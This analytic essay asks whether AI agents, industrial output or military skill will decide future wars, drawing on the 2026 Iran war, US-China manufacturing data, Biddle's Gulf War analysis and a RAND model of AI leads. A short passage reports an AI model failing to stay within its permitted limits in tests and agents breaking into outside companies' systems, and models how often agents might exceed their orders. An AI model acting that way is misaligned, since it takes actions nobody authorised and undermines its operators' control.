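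The 2026 war with Iran showed how quickly a modern force uses up its weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated that in seven weeks the United States used half its THAAD interceptors and almost half its Patriots, both of which shoot down ballistic missiles (Fortune, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* puts the number of Patriots used at between 1,060 and 1,430. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) puts American deliveries of Patriots for the whole fiscal year at 172.

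*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS study by Park, puts production of the latest Patriot missiles at about 650 a year, half of them for allies. During the 39-day main campaign, American forces fired roughly 27 to 37 Patriots a day, while the manufacturer made fewer than two a day. The manufacturer hopes to reach 2,000 a year, or between five and six a day.

In a war that short, current production hardly matters. At two missiles a day, factories would make fewer than 80 Patriots in 39 days. The stock on the first day matters more, and it depends on orders placed years earlier. Park's figures for two other missiles show the effect of those orders. American forces fired more than 1,100 JASSM cruise missiles, which aircraft launch at targets on land, and should replace them within months because the Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade. They also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks,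 which ships can launch at similar targets. The Pentagon had bought only 86 of those a year, and replacing them will take until late 2030.

More money cannot shorten the wait for missiles by much. JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026) estimates that even with full funding, the United States would need about 3.5 to 6 years to build the stocks its defence strategy requires for four important missiles. JINSA campaigns for a strong US military, but CSIS also finds that time is now a bigger obstacle than money.

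AI may make the shortage worse. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, US forces used AI software to choose targets faster and carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of their attack on Iran. An army that finds targets faster also runs out of missiles sooner, unless the software helps it use fewer for each target.

### The will to fight

In a limited war, a state fights for a particular aim and uses only part of its strength. Most wars are limited, at least for the stronger side, and stakes can then matter more than technology because they affect how much each side commits. If a state has ten times its enemy's strength but commits only 2 percent of it, it fights with the equivalent of 20 percent of the enemy's full strength. An enemy that commits half of its own strength brings more to the war. If AI doubled the first state's strength and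 nothing else changed, that state would still bring the equivalent of only 40 percent, compared with the enemy's 50 percent.

The United States had better technology than the Taliban in almost every respect, but it withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. American leaders could have sent a much larger force, but they judged that the aim did not justify doing so. Smarter weapons would not necessarily have changed that judgment.

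However, AI could reduce the casualties and expense that often lead governments to give up on distant wars. A state that fought mainly with cheap machines might be willing to continue for far longer. The 2 percent in the example could become 5 percent, which would be enough to match the enemy even without any gain in strength. The limited-war argument is therefore strongest if agents improve a state's weapons, and weaker if they reduce its casualties and expense.

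How much each side cares about the outcome also matters. China's leaders may value Taiwan more than American voters do. If so, a moderate American lead in technology might not be enough to keep the United States in a long war there.

### Winning without getting the result

Even a complete victory on the battlefield may not produce the result that the winner wanted. Weisiger writes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan, and that a lack of military strength was not the reason. He doubts that AI-written propaganda would solve the problem, because even the best-worded message will not persuade people to act against their core interests. Such propaganda might even harden nationalist resistance if people suspected that every friendly message came from the occupier's AI.

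This applies mainly to wars in which the winner has to govern people afterwards. If the aim is to sink an invasion fleet, military success and the political result are nearly the same thing.

The last two arguments, about weak will and stubborn populations, are reasons to doubt that agents will decide everything, but they give no reason to think that factories will. Both problems limit the value of every kind of military strength. The United States had far more ships, aircraft and factories than the Taliban and still did not get the result it wanted. The case for industry therefore depends on the need to hold ground and replace losses.

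### How the United States and China compare

The table's American data on shipbuilding come from the White House, those on the fleet from Admiral Daryl Caudle's Senate testimony, and those on missiles from Park. Most of the Chinese data come from the OECD and the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Aris's *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (2026) gives the manufacturing shares, using World Bank data.

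| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial ships | less than 1 percent of ships | more than half of world deliveries |
| Naval fleet | 291 ships | about 332 ships |
| Missiles | yearly output of about 650 Patriots, 96 THAAD interceptors and fewer than 200 Tomahawks | a stock of 3,450 land-based missiles |
| Share of world manufacturing | about 17 percent | about 28 percent |

Geopolitical Monitor cites a leaked US Navy briefing that put China's shipbuilding capacity at 232 times America's. But nearly all of that capacity builds merchant ships, and a yard that makes bulk carriers can't simply switch to destroyers, which need radars, weapons and specialised workers. These merchant yards would be more immediately useful for repairing damaged ships and replacing lost transports.

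The figures also leave out allies. China, South Korea and Japan built 91 percent of the tonnage completed in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), so most of the capacity outside China belongs to two US treaty allies. US law generally prevents the navy from buying foreign-built warships, although a president can make exceptions.

This help may shrink. World Ports' *China's three major shipbuilding indicators rank 1st globally in Q1 2026* (2026) reports, from official Chinese data, that Chinese yards won 84.9 percent of new orders in the first quarter of 2026. Yang (2026) puts South Korea's share at 12.8 percent and Japan's at 1.4 percent. Yards deliver ships a few years after they are ordered, so if this quarter is typical, the allies will build a much smaller share of the world's ships by the end of the decade. However, one quarter is a short period, and these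 figures measure ships by the weight they can carry, which favours large, simple vessels.

China's navy overtook the US Navy in number of ships between 2015 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025), and Geopolitical Monitor gives a projection of 435 Chinese ships by 2030. But a ship count gives a frigate the same weight as an aircraft carrier, and it doesn't reflect the American lead under water. Defence Industry Europe counts about 71 American nuclear-powered submarines of all types and only nine Chinese nuclear-powered attack submarines, though China also has 46 modern conventional submarines, which are well suited to nearby waters.

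Geography favours China in a war over Taiwan. Chinese ships would fight close to their ports and under cover of missiles on the mainland. The United States has about 100 ships deployed on any given day, but they are spread around the world, and reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific.

The quality of China's forces is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service notes that they last fought a war in the 1970s and that Xi Jinping appears to have removed or sidelined more than 100 senior officers since 2022. Park suggests that American combat experience may help deter China until the missile stocks recover, though a navy may not learn much about fighting China from fighting Iran.

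The missile figures are not directly comparable, since the American ones are yearly output and the Chinese one is a stock. China does not publish its output, but it added 50 DF-26 intermediate-range missiles in 2025, for a total of 550, according to US intelligence testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026). Its factories must have made at least 50, plus replacements for any missiles fired in tests or retired.

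Manufacturing share is the closest modern equivalent of Kennedy's measure. China now leads the United States on it by about 1.6 to one, a much smaller advantage than the American lead over Japan in 1938, which was more than seven to one. The United States, the Eurozone and Japan together have a 37 percent share, more than China's. On Kennedy's reasoning, China would be the favourite in a long war against the United States alone, but not against a coalition that held together.

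The trend is less favourable to the coalition. *A New Study Finds the US Share of Global Manufacturing Will Fall* (2025), from ITIF, a US think tank that favours industrial policy, reports a UN projection that the US share will be 11 percent by 2030. ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) finds that OECD countries made 58 percent of the world's advanced-industry output in 2022, down from 64 percent ten years earlier. Neither figure measures how much of a country's industry could make weapons. A furniture factory, for example, adds to manufacturing output but would be of little use for making interceptors.

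### Could agents build the factories too?

People who expect AI agents to decide which state gains the advantage have a good reply to these figures. Aschenbrenner claims that the state with the best agents will soon have the most industry too. If he is right, today's shipyard counts are a poor guide to future strength, as the fleets of 1938 were for the Pacific war.

Fearon partly agrees. He thinks the most important military effects of AGI may go to whoever uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient, but he expects success in this to depend more on government and society than on AGI. Building a new drone swarm takes production lines and thousands of small decisions, made by people who have conflicting interests and keep information to themselves.

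The reply holds only if machines can do most physical work. Vision of Humanity cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. This probably understates what robots could do in factories, which are tidier than homes and where ordinary industrial robots already do fixed jobs very well. But the finding does suggest that robots are far from replacing the electricians and welders who build a shipyard.

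The leader in AI agents would also need parts to build its first robots. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed 32,200. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and in actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. It has also tightened export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. If the United States led in agents and wanted to overtake China, it might have to buy its first generation of robot workers, or at least their magnets, from China.

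And industry would have to grow fast enough to close the gap before a war. If the leader starts with a fraction s of its rival's output, and the two grow at yearly rates g and r, the time to catch up is

T = ln(1/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

The table applies this to a 50-to-one gap in commercial shipbuilding, with an American lead in agents that raises output by 30 percent a year. The growth rates are illustrative.

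| | China grows 5 percent a year | China grows 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 2 years | 6 years |
| Commercial shipbuilding | 18 years | 49 years |

If China can use similar agents in its own factories, most of the American advantage disappears, as the second column shows.

A government can also make one industry grow much faster than the rest by moving workers and machines into it. American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1939 to 96,000 in 1944, roughly 75 percent a year, partly because car companies switched to making aircraft. If American shipbuilding grew at that rate and China's grew 5 percent a year, the gap between them would close in about eight years. But the United States had the world's largest manufacturing sector to draw on in 1939, whereas China has the largest today.

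Finally, the reply holds only if the rival waits. A state that is ahead in ships and missiles but expects to be behind in ten years has a reason to fight sooner. The reply is therefore weak for a war over Taiwan before 2030, which both sides would fight largely with what they already have.

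## The case that skill in using both will decide

Two armies with the same weapons and software can get very different results from them. The third view is that this difference will matter more than the number of agents or ships. The line "Innovation does not equal advantage," from the *Modern War Journal* (2026) of the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, sums up this view.

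Testing this view requires saying what skill consists of, and the American political scientist Stephen Biddle has probably come closest to doing so.

### Biddle's theory of force employment

Force employment means the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. Biddle's theory is that an army has to limit its exposure to firepower. By 1914 guns had become so deadly that soldiers who crossed open ground in large groups usually died, and later weapons have mostly increased the distance at which this happens. Since 1918 the best armies have limited their exposure with a set of methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Small units spread out, hide and move independently while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Infantry, tanks and artillery support one another. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves.

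These methods are hard to learn. Units that move independently need junior leaders who can make their own decisions, and a government that fears a coup may not want to train such leaders.

Biddle expects better enemy weapons to do relatively little harm to an army that has mastered the modern system, but more harm with each new generation to an army that has not. New technology should therefore widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but change little when two skilled armies fight each other. A larger army likewise gains little from its numbers if its soldiers die before they can fight.

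According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of Biddle's book *Military Power*, Biddle tested his theory on three campaigns that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology, and then with statistics and computer simulation. In Operation Michael in 1918, the German army broke through on the Western Front, although the weapons of the time had supposedly made that impossible. In Operation Goodwood in 1944, the British failed to break out of their Normandy beachhead despite having more tanks and aircraft. The third case, the 1991 Gulf War, matters most here because Aschenbrenner uses it to argue nearly the opposite of Biddle's theory.

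### What decided the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks in the 1991 Gulf War while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He credits the coalition's technological lead of a few decades, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

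*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) tries to explain why so few coalition soldiers died in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times higher. Even the most accurate published prewar forecast of coalition casualties was about three times too high.

Six weeks of bombing do not explain the result, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. That is more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

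Better tanks are not a sufficient explanation either. The US Marines mostly drove 1960s tanks without thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost to a highly skilled mock enemy with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks that Iraq's best troops used.

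Biddle argues that the losses were so one-sided because the Iraqis' mistakes created openings, and the coalition had both the weapons and the skill to exploit them. Iraqi incompetence alone does not explain the result, because other armies have fought just as badly without suffering such lopsided losses.

He gives three examples from the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. In the flat desert the piles were visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went through them. The Guard's artillery gave its tanks almost no support. Its forward observation posts failed to warn the main force that a ground attack was coming, although a one-word radio message would have been enough.

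The lack of warning hurt the Iraqis more because coalition aircraft had been bombing them for weeks. Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their tanks, and when American tanks opened fire, many seem to have mistaken it for another air raid and left their tanks empty. The bombing therefore helped win that fight even though it didn't destroy the tanks.

### Refighting one battle by computer

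On 26 February 1991, a US cavalry regiment met a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while their fire destroyed one American vehicle. The US Army and a research institute later built a simulation of the battle that they could rerun under different conditions. The table shows how many of the 68 American vehicles were lost in each of seven versions.

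| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
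| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

If the Iraqis correct only one mistake, they destroy at most three more American vehicles, but if they correct both, they destroy nearly 50 more and their own losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew sees a target. American sights can't detect it at long range, so the two sides fight at a distance where the Iraqis can see too.

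The value of the technology also depends on Iraqi mistakes. Thermal sights save 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis make both mistakes, but 37 when they have received a warning and are ready to shoot. American skill matters as well. In another version, the regiment arrives strung out after its long march, as a poorly trained unit might, and loses more than 25 vehicles despite having all its technology.

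This simulation covers a single battle, and its results depend on how its designers modelled tanks and crews. The Americans also attacked a larger force in prepared positions, which is difficult for any army. But before counting the losses, the designers decided whether the Iraqis dug in and sent a warning, so they did not judge skill by who won.

### What the Gulf War suggests about AI agents

Biddle explains why the coalition's losses were so low, not why it won. He thinks a competent Iraqi army would probably have inflicted at least as many casualties as prewar forecasts predicted. The coalition had complete control of the air, so it might well have won anyway. The war therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large technological lead can be decisive against an army that makes serious mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about a war with China, unless Chinese commanders would make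 similar mistakes.

Aschenbrenner could reply that digging in worked only because the sensors of 1991 could not see through soil. Sensors designed with the help of AI agents might make a buried tank as easy to find as an exposed one. Biddle's theory is based on twentieth-century wars, when hiding was still possible, so it cannot rule this out.

Agents might also supply some of the skill. A simple program could have detected that the Iraqi observation posts had stopped reporting and alerted the main force, although it couldn't have dug the holes for the tanks, and a commander could have ignored its warning. The gap that Biddle describes will shrink if agents mostly prevent mistakes, because that will help badly trained armies more than good ones, but it will grow if agents mostly find and exploit an enemy's mistakes.

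Biddle warned in 1996 against cutting training to pay for new weapons. The same warning might apply to a defence ministry that cuts exercises to buy computing power.

### How armies adopted electricity

Biddle compares armies on the battlefield, while Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, study how armed forces absorb a technology over several decades and how much this depends on the civilian economy. They chose electricity because it is a general-purpose technology, as they expect AI to be. Such technologies keep improving, come to be used almost everywhere, and work best after other technologies have changed to fit them.

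According to Ding and Dafoe, a general-purpose technology changes armed forces in two ways. It has many military uses, most of them modest, and it makes the factories that supply the armed forces more productive. Both effects take a long time. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, after factories had changed their layout.

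Their main claim about advantage, the "industrial dependency hypothesis", is that armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in a general-purpose technology gain the most from it. Most of the engineers and investment are in the civilian economy, so an army can't easily develop such a technology by itself.

Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain and Russia up to the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to adopt electricity. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. It had good electric mines, and in 1904 it became the first to jam an enemy's radio in war. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts, which it could not get once the First World War began.

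In 1914 the German army defeated the Russians at Tannenberg and captured 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry than Russia, and its codebreakers could read German ciphers and track German ships.

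Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its army may have been worse at adopting anything new. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare the two countries' submarines, which were also new but had few uses outside the military. Russia did better with submarines. It had 18 before the war, and its best classes were about as good as foreign ones. This suggests that the lack of an electrical industry, and not only general backwardness, held the Russian army back.

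The comparison is imperfect, because the submarines needed electrical equipment and Russia depended on Germany for the submarines' engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that one case can't establish a general rule.

Organisations also caused delays. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a normal part of operations. Senior officers disliked it because it let people on land give orders to captains who had previously been in sole charge at sea. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, half a century after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

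People at the time were also bad at predicting which uses of electricity would matter. Many expected a war-winning electric weapon, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Communications turned out to matter much more. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

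### Will AI take as long?

Ding and Dafoe conclude that people pay too much attention to AI weapons. They expect larger effects from improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing. They also think an army will need many ordinary AI engineers, who can adapt general models to particular jobs, more than a few star researchers. If AI takes as long as electricity did, its most important military effects could arrive as late as the 2050s, about forty years after the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s.

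That date now looks too late, though the reasoning behind it is still useful. Ding and Dafoe wrote before AI agents could do much useful work. An agent can write some of the software that connects it to an army's existing systems, whereas a dynamo could not train electricians or redesign a factory. They also mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did. But writing software faster will not stop officers from protecting their authority, as the US Navy's captains did.

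Several of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI also saw adoption as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. This is his opinion, but it fits the history of electricity well.

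### What the US military does with AI agents

The best-known example of military adoption is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models. It had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two thirds of the Pentagon's 3 million military and civilian staff.

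These figures do not all count the same thing. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* gives an earlier figure of one million "unique users", which normally means everyone who has used a service at least once. The September figure is the most informative because it covers a single week, but it counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who worked with an agent all day.

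Much of the use is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that in the platform's first months, staff used it to write memos, make slides and draft award nominations. Some service members doubted that it could do much more, and some officials worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. By June, Pentagon officials were boasting that they used it to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

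Agents play a growing part. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the platform had more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July, or about one for every 17 users. The Pentagon was also testing agents that do some of the paperwork needed to approve new software. This may be important because slow approval is one reason better software doesn't reach the people who need it.

If the platform saved each of its 2 million weekly users an hour of such office work a week (an assumed figure), the Pentagon would gain the equivalent of roughly 50,000 full-time employees, or less than 2 percent of its staff. That would be worthwhile, but it would hardly change who wins a war. Pentagon officials claim that the platform already speeds up operations and decisions, which would matter far more, but user numbers aren't enough to confirm this. The use of AI to select targets in the Iran campaign is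 closer to what a commander would need.

The platform also shows how slowly a new model can reach its users. The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, reported the rollout on 1 September, almost seven months later. If the length of task that the best agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal gives, it would have more than tripled in that time. Staff could use Google's Gemini in the meantime. But if a state's models are six months ahead of its rival's and it takes seven months longer to give each one to its forces, those forces will be using models a month behind the rival's.

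### Can commanders rely on agents?

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the Pentagon should put groups of AI agents under human commanders instead of treating them as office tools. The commanders would set goals and let the agents work out how to achieve them, even when the agents are cut off from headquarters. Nichols learned this style of command in the US military and has tried it on dozens of agents that he runs at home as a hobby. His experience suggests that one person can direct many agents, but his agents don't face an enemy trying to deceive or jam them.

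A commander would first need to know what each agent can do. Nichols suggests using METR's detailed results as a kind of qualification record. They show that Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer therefore can't safely assume, as they usually can with a soldier, that an agent that does a difficult job well can also do an easier version of it. The officer may also have to learn an agent's weaknesses again whenever a new model arrives.

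An agent can also finish its task but do things nobody authorised. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. Earlier in the year, agents had broken into outside companies' systems. In a military operation, the same fault could lead to an attack on a target no commander had chosen.

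Running more agents increases this danger. Suppose an agent exceeds its orders in one mission out of a thousand, and that the missions are independent. The chance of at least one such incident in n missions is

1 − 0.999^n

If each mission independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 10 percent over 100 missions and 63 percent over 1,000. A state with five times as many agents as its rival could have five times as many incidents, unless it also supervises them better. Even one incident might be unacceptable in a crisis between nuclear powers, so some governments may decide to use only a small part of their agents for dangerous missions. That would make a large lead in numbers less valuable.

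Nichols answers that commanders must accept responsibility for everything their agents do, because an agent cannot be held accountable as a subordinate can. This clarifies who is to blame but does not make the agents more reliable.

### Who controls the models

A state can also lack full control of its agents because it does not own them. OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that provides an AI model can also set conditions on its use and may be able to withdraw it. Shipbuilders are often private companies too, but a navy keeps the ships it has paid for.

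The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how this can become a military problem. The Trumpet's *The War Over AI Warfare* says that US special forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It says Anthropic asked about the operation, and relations broke down when it did not get a satisfactory answer. The Trumpet is a religious magazine and not a strong source on how the dispute began, but it quotes a letter of 9 January in which the Pentagon said it wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

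The Pentagon wanted the law to set the limits, whereas Anthropic wanted its own rules to apply as well. Both sides have reasonable arguments. Elected governments, unlike companies, are answerable for how they fight. But the law on surveillance and autonomous weapons was largely written for older technology, and a company may know better than its customer where its model is likely to fail.

Using several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them. By September 2026 GenAI.mil offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal by one company would not leave staff without AI. It could still leave them without the best model. If a lead of a few months is decisive, this is a serious risk, because a state could lose that lead when the leading company refuses. China's government can probably put more pressure on its companies than the American government can, so it may be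 less likely to face an open refusal.

Nichols would rather have military units run models they control. They could download open-weight models, which no company could switch off during a war. But the strongest models are usually closed, and a rival's army can download the same open ones.

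## Whether a lead in AI agents grows or fades

A state that is six months ahead in AI agents might use them to speed up its research and soon be a year ahead, or its rival might copy the best models and catch up. Factories and skill will matter more if leads usually fade, but a leader whose advantage grows could eventually afford to build the factories too.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models this question mathematically, with a leader and a follower that can be countries or blocs. Three gaps separate them. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. Together with ordinary capital, these gaps produce an income gap, Δy.

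Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0.7 means a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as the leader has enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

rate of change of Δx = λx Δx + β Δz

rate of change of Δz = λz Δz + ρ Δx

rate of change of Δh = λh Δh + μ Δy

The table gives the meaning of each symbol, the range that Sytsma simulates, and the values in two of his example cases.

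| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Development flywheel | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap grows (positive) or fades (negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
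| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A λ of −0.14 means that a gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. Rivals close gaps by copying technology, adopting it later and building their own data centres. β and ρ tend to widen them. For example, if companies in the leading state use agents in thousands of offices, developers can see where the agents fail and improve them, and more companies then start using the better agents.

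When the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, deployment slows. β then applies to the hardware gap instead of the deployment gap, because developers can only learn from AI that is running.

### How a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion

In Sytsma's model, an intelligence explosion means that λx is positive, so a lead in technology widens by itself. Even slow widening meets this definition. With a λx of 0.01, the technology gap, measured in logarithms, would take 69 years to double on its own.

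A lead can also grow when λx is negative. With ample hardware, this happens if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the cycle in which use improves technology and technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. If hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the condition is

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here the leader spends part of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it, and earns still more. μ also appears on the right because a hardware lead itself raises income, and some of that income is spent on more hardware, so the hardware gap fades more slowly.

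Sytsma designed the "development flywheel" case to show that a lead can grow without an explosion. In this case, all three gaps fade fairly quickly by themselves, and the AI is only about as productive as a person. The lead still grows because βρ (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) exceeds λxλz (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Solving the equations shows that the logarithm of the income gap doubles about once a year, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after one year and sixteenfold after two.

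The leader would soon run short of hardware, because in this case the hardware gap grows more slowly than the deployment gap. The lead still grows after that (βμ is 0.09, against 0.02 on the right), but the logarithm of the income gap now takes about four and a half years to double. At that rate, the income gap would take roughly 12 years to grow from twofold to a hundredfold.

In the "stable gap" case with scarce hardware, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the follower catches up, but very slowly. The equations imply that a ninefold income gap would take about 32 years to shrink to threefold.

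The same case would diverge if hardware were ample, because βρ would be 0.08, greater than λxλz at 0.0225. The follower catches up only because the leader can't run as much AI as it wants. A shortage of chips or electricity can therefore protect a state that is behind, provided the leader faces the shortage too.

Whether a lead grows also depends heavily on how much the leader invests. Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put this year's spending by the largest American technology companies at about 2 percent of American GDP, which would make μ roughly 0.02. If the gaps fade as they do in the stable gap case, β would then have to exceed 0.975, almost the top of its range, for the lead to grow. At 5 percent of GDP, β would have to exceed only 0.3, and at 10 percent only 0.075. These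 thresholds depend on a rough link between spending and μ, but they suggest that a government could stop a lead from fading by spending much more, even without a breakthrough.

Nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI. Sytsma acknowledges this and lets each range from no effect to a very strong one. This range favours divergence when hardware is ample, because if β and ρ are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, their product exceeds the flywheel's threshold of 0.04 about five times in six.

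### What the simulations show

Sytsma simulated 4,000 contests with values drawn at random from these ranges. The follower eventually caught up in 20 to 24 percent of them, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. The table shows how many contests reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 percent | 39 percent |
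| 6 months | 53 percent | 45 percent |
| 12 months | 57 percent | 46 percent |
| 24 months | 62 percent | 58 percent |

The leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If both then spent a tenth of their income on AI hardware, the leader would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

In the contests that diverged without reaching this level, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. In Sytsma's terms these leads are still decisive economic advantages, because they are growing, but a rival that far behind could presumably still fight a war or build a large navy.

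The percentages in the table depend on the range chosen for λx and are not probabilities. The simulations draw λx uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which assumes that progress is self-reinforcing (λx is above zero) in about 62.5 percent of contests. The lead always grows in those contests, because every other λ is negative and nothing in the model can offset the explosive growth. A range that stopped at zero would have given very different results.

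A hundredfold gap appeared in roughly 78 percent of contests with an explosion (a positive λx) and 5 percent of those without. More than half of the contests without an explosion converged. The 78 and 5 percent figures are estimates based on the expected split of the 4,000 contests, about 2,500 of which should have had a positive λx and about 1,500 a negative one. Of the 2,024 contests that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx.

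Assuming only a 10 percent chance that λx is positive lowers the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from about half to about 13 percent. That share also depends on the assumed ranges for β, ρ and the other parameters. The finding that the outcome depends almost entirely on the sign of λx seems robust.

### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income reaches five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. The table shows how often this prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

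| Strength of denial | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Medium | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Strong | 12 percent | 93 percent |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of about 1.3 years with an explosion and about 7 years without one. A milder strategy of trying to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI prevented fewer than one in five gaps, even without an explosion. The figures for contests without an explosion come from only about 80 cases, so they are less precise than they look.

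The assumptions explain most of the difference. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so if λx is 0.3, the lead still grows quickly. In the development flywheel case with scarce hardware, the same policy would change the comparison from 0.09 against 0.02 to 0.044 against 0.042, which almost stops the divergence. Acting earlier also helps. With an explosion, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began when the gap was small.

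It isn't obvious how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions. It would need to control something the leader can't easily replace, as China does with the magnets in drone motors and robot joints. Copying or stealing the leader's models would be cheaper for the follower and would lower λx directly. Neither strategy that Sytsma tests focuses mainly on copying or theft, so the simulations may understate what a follower could do.

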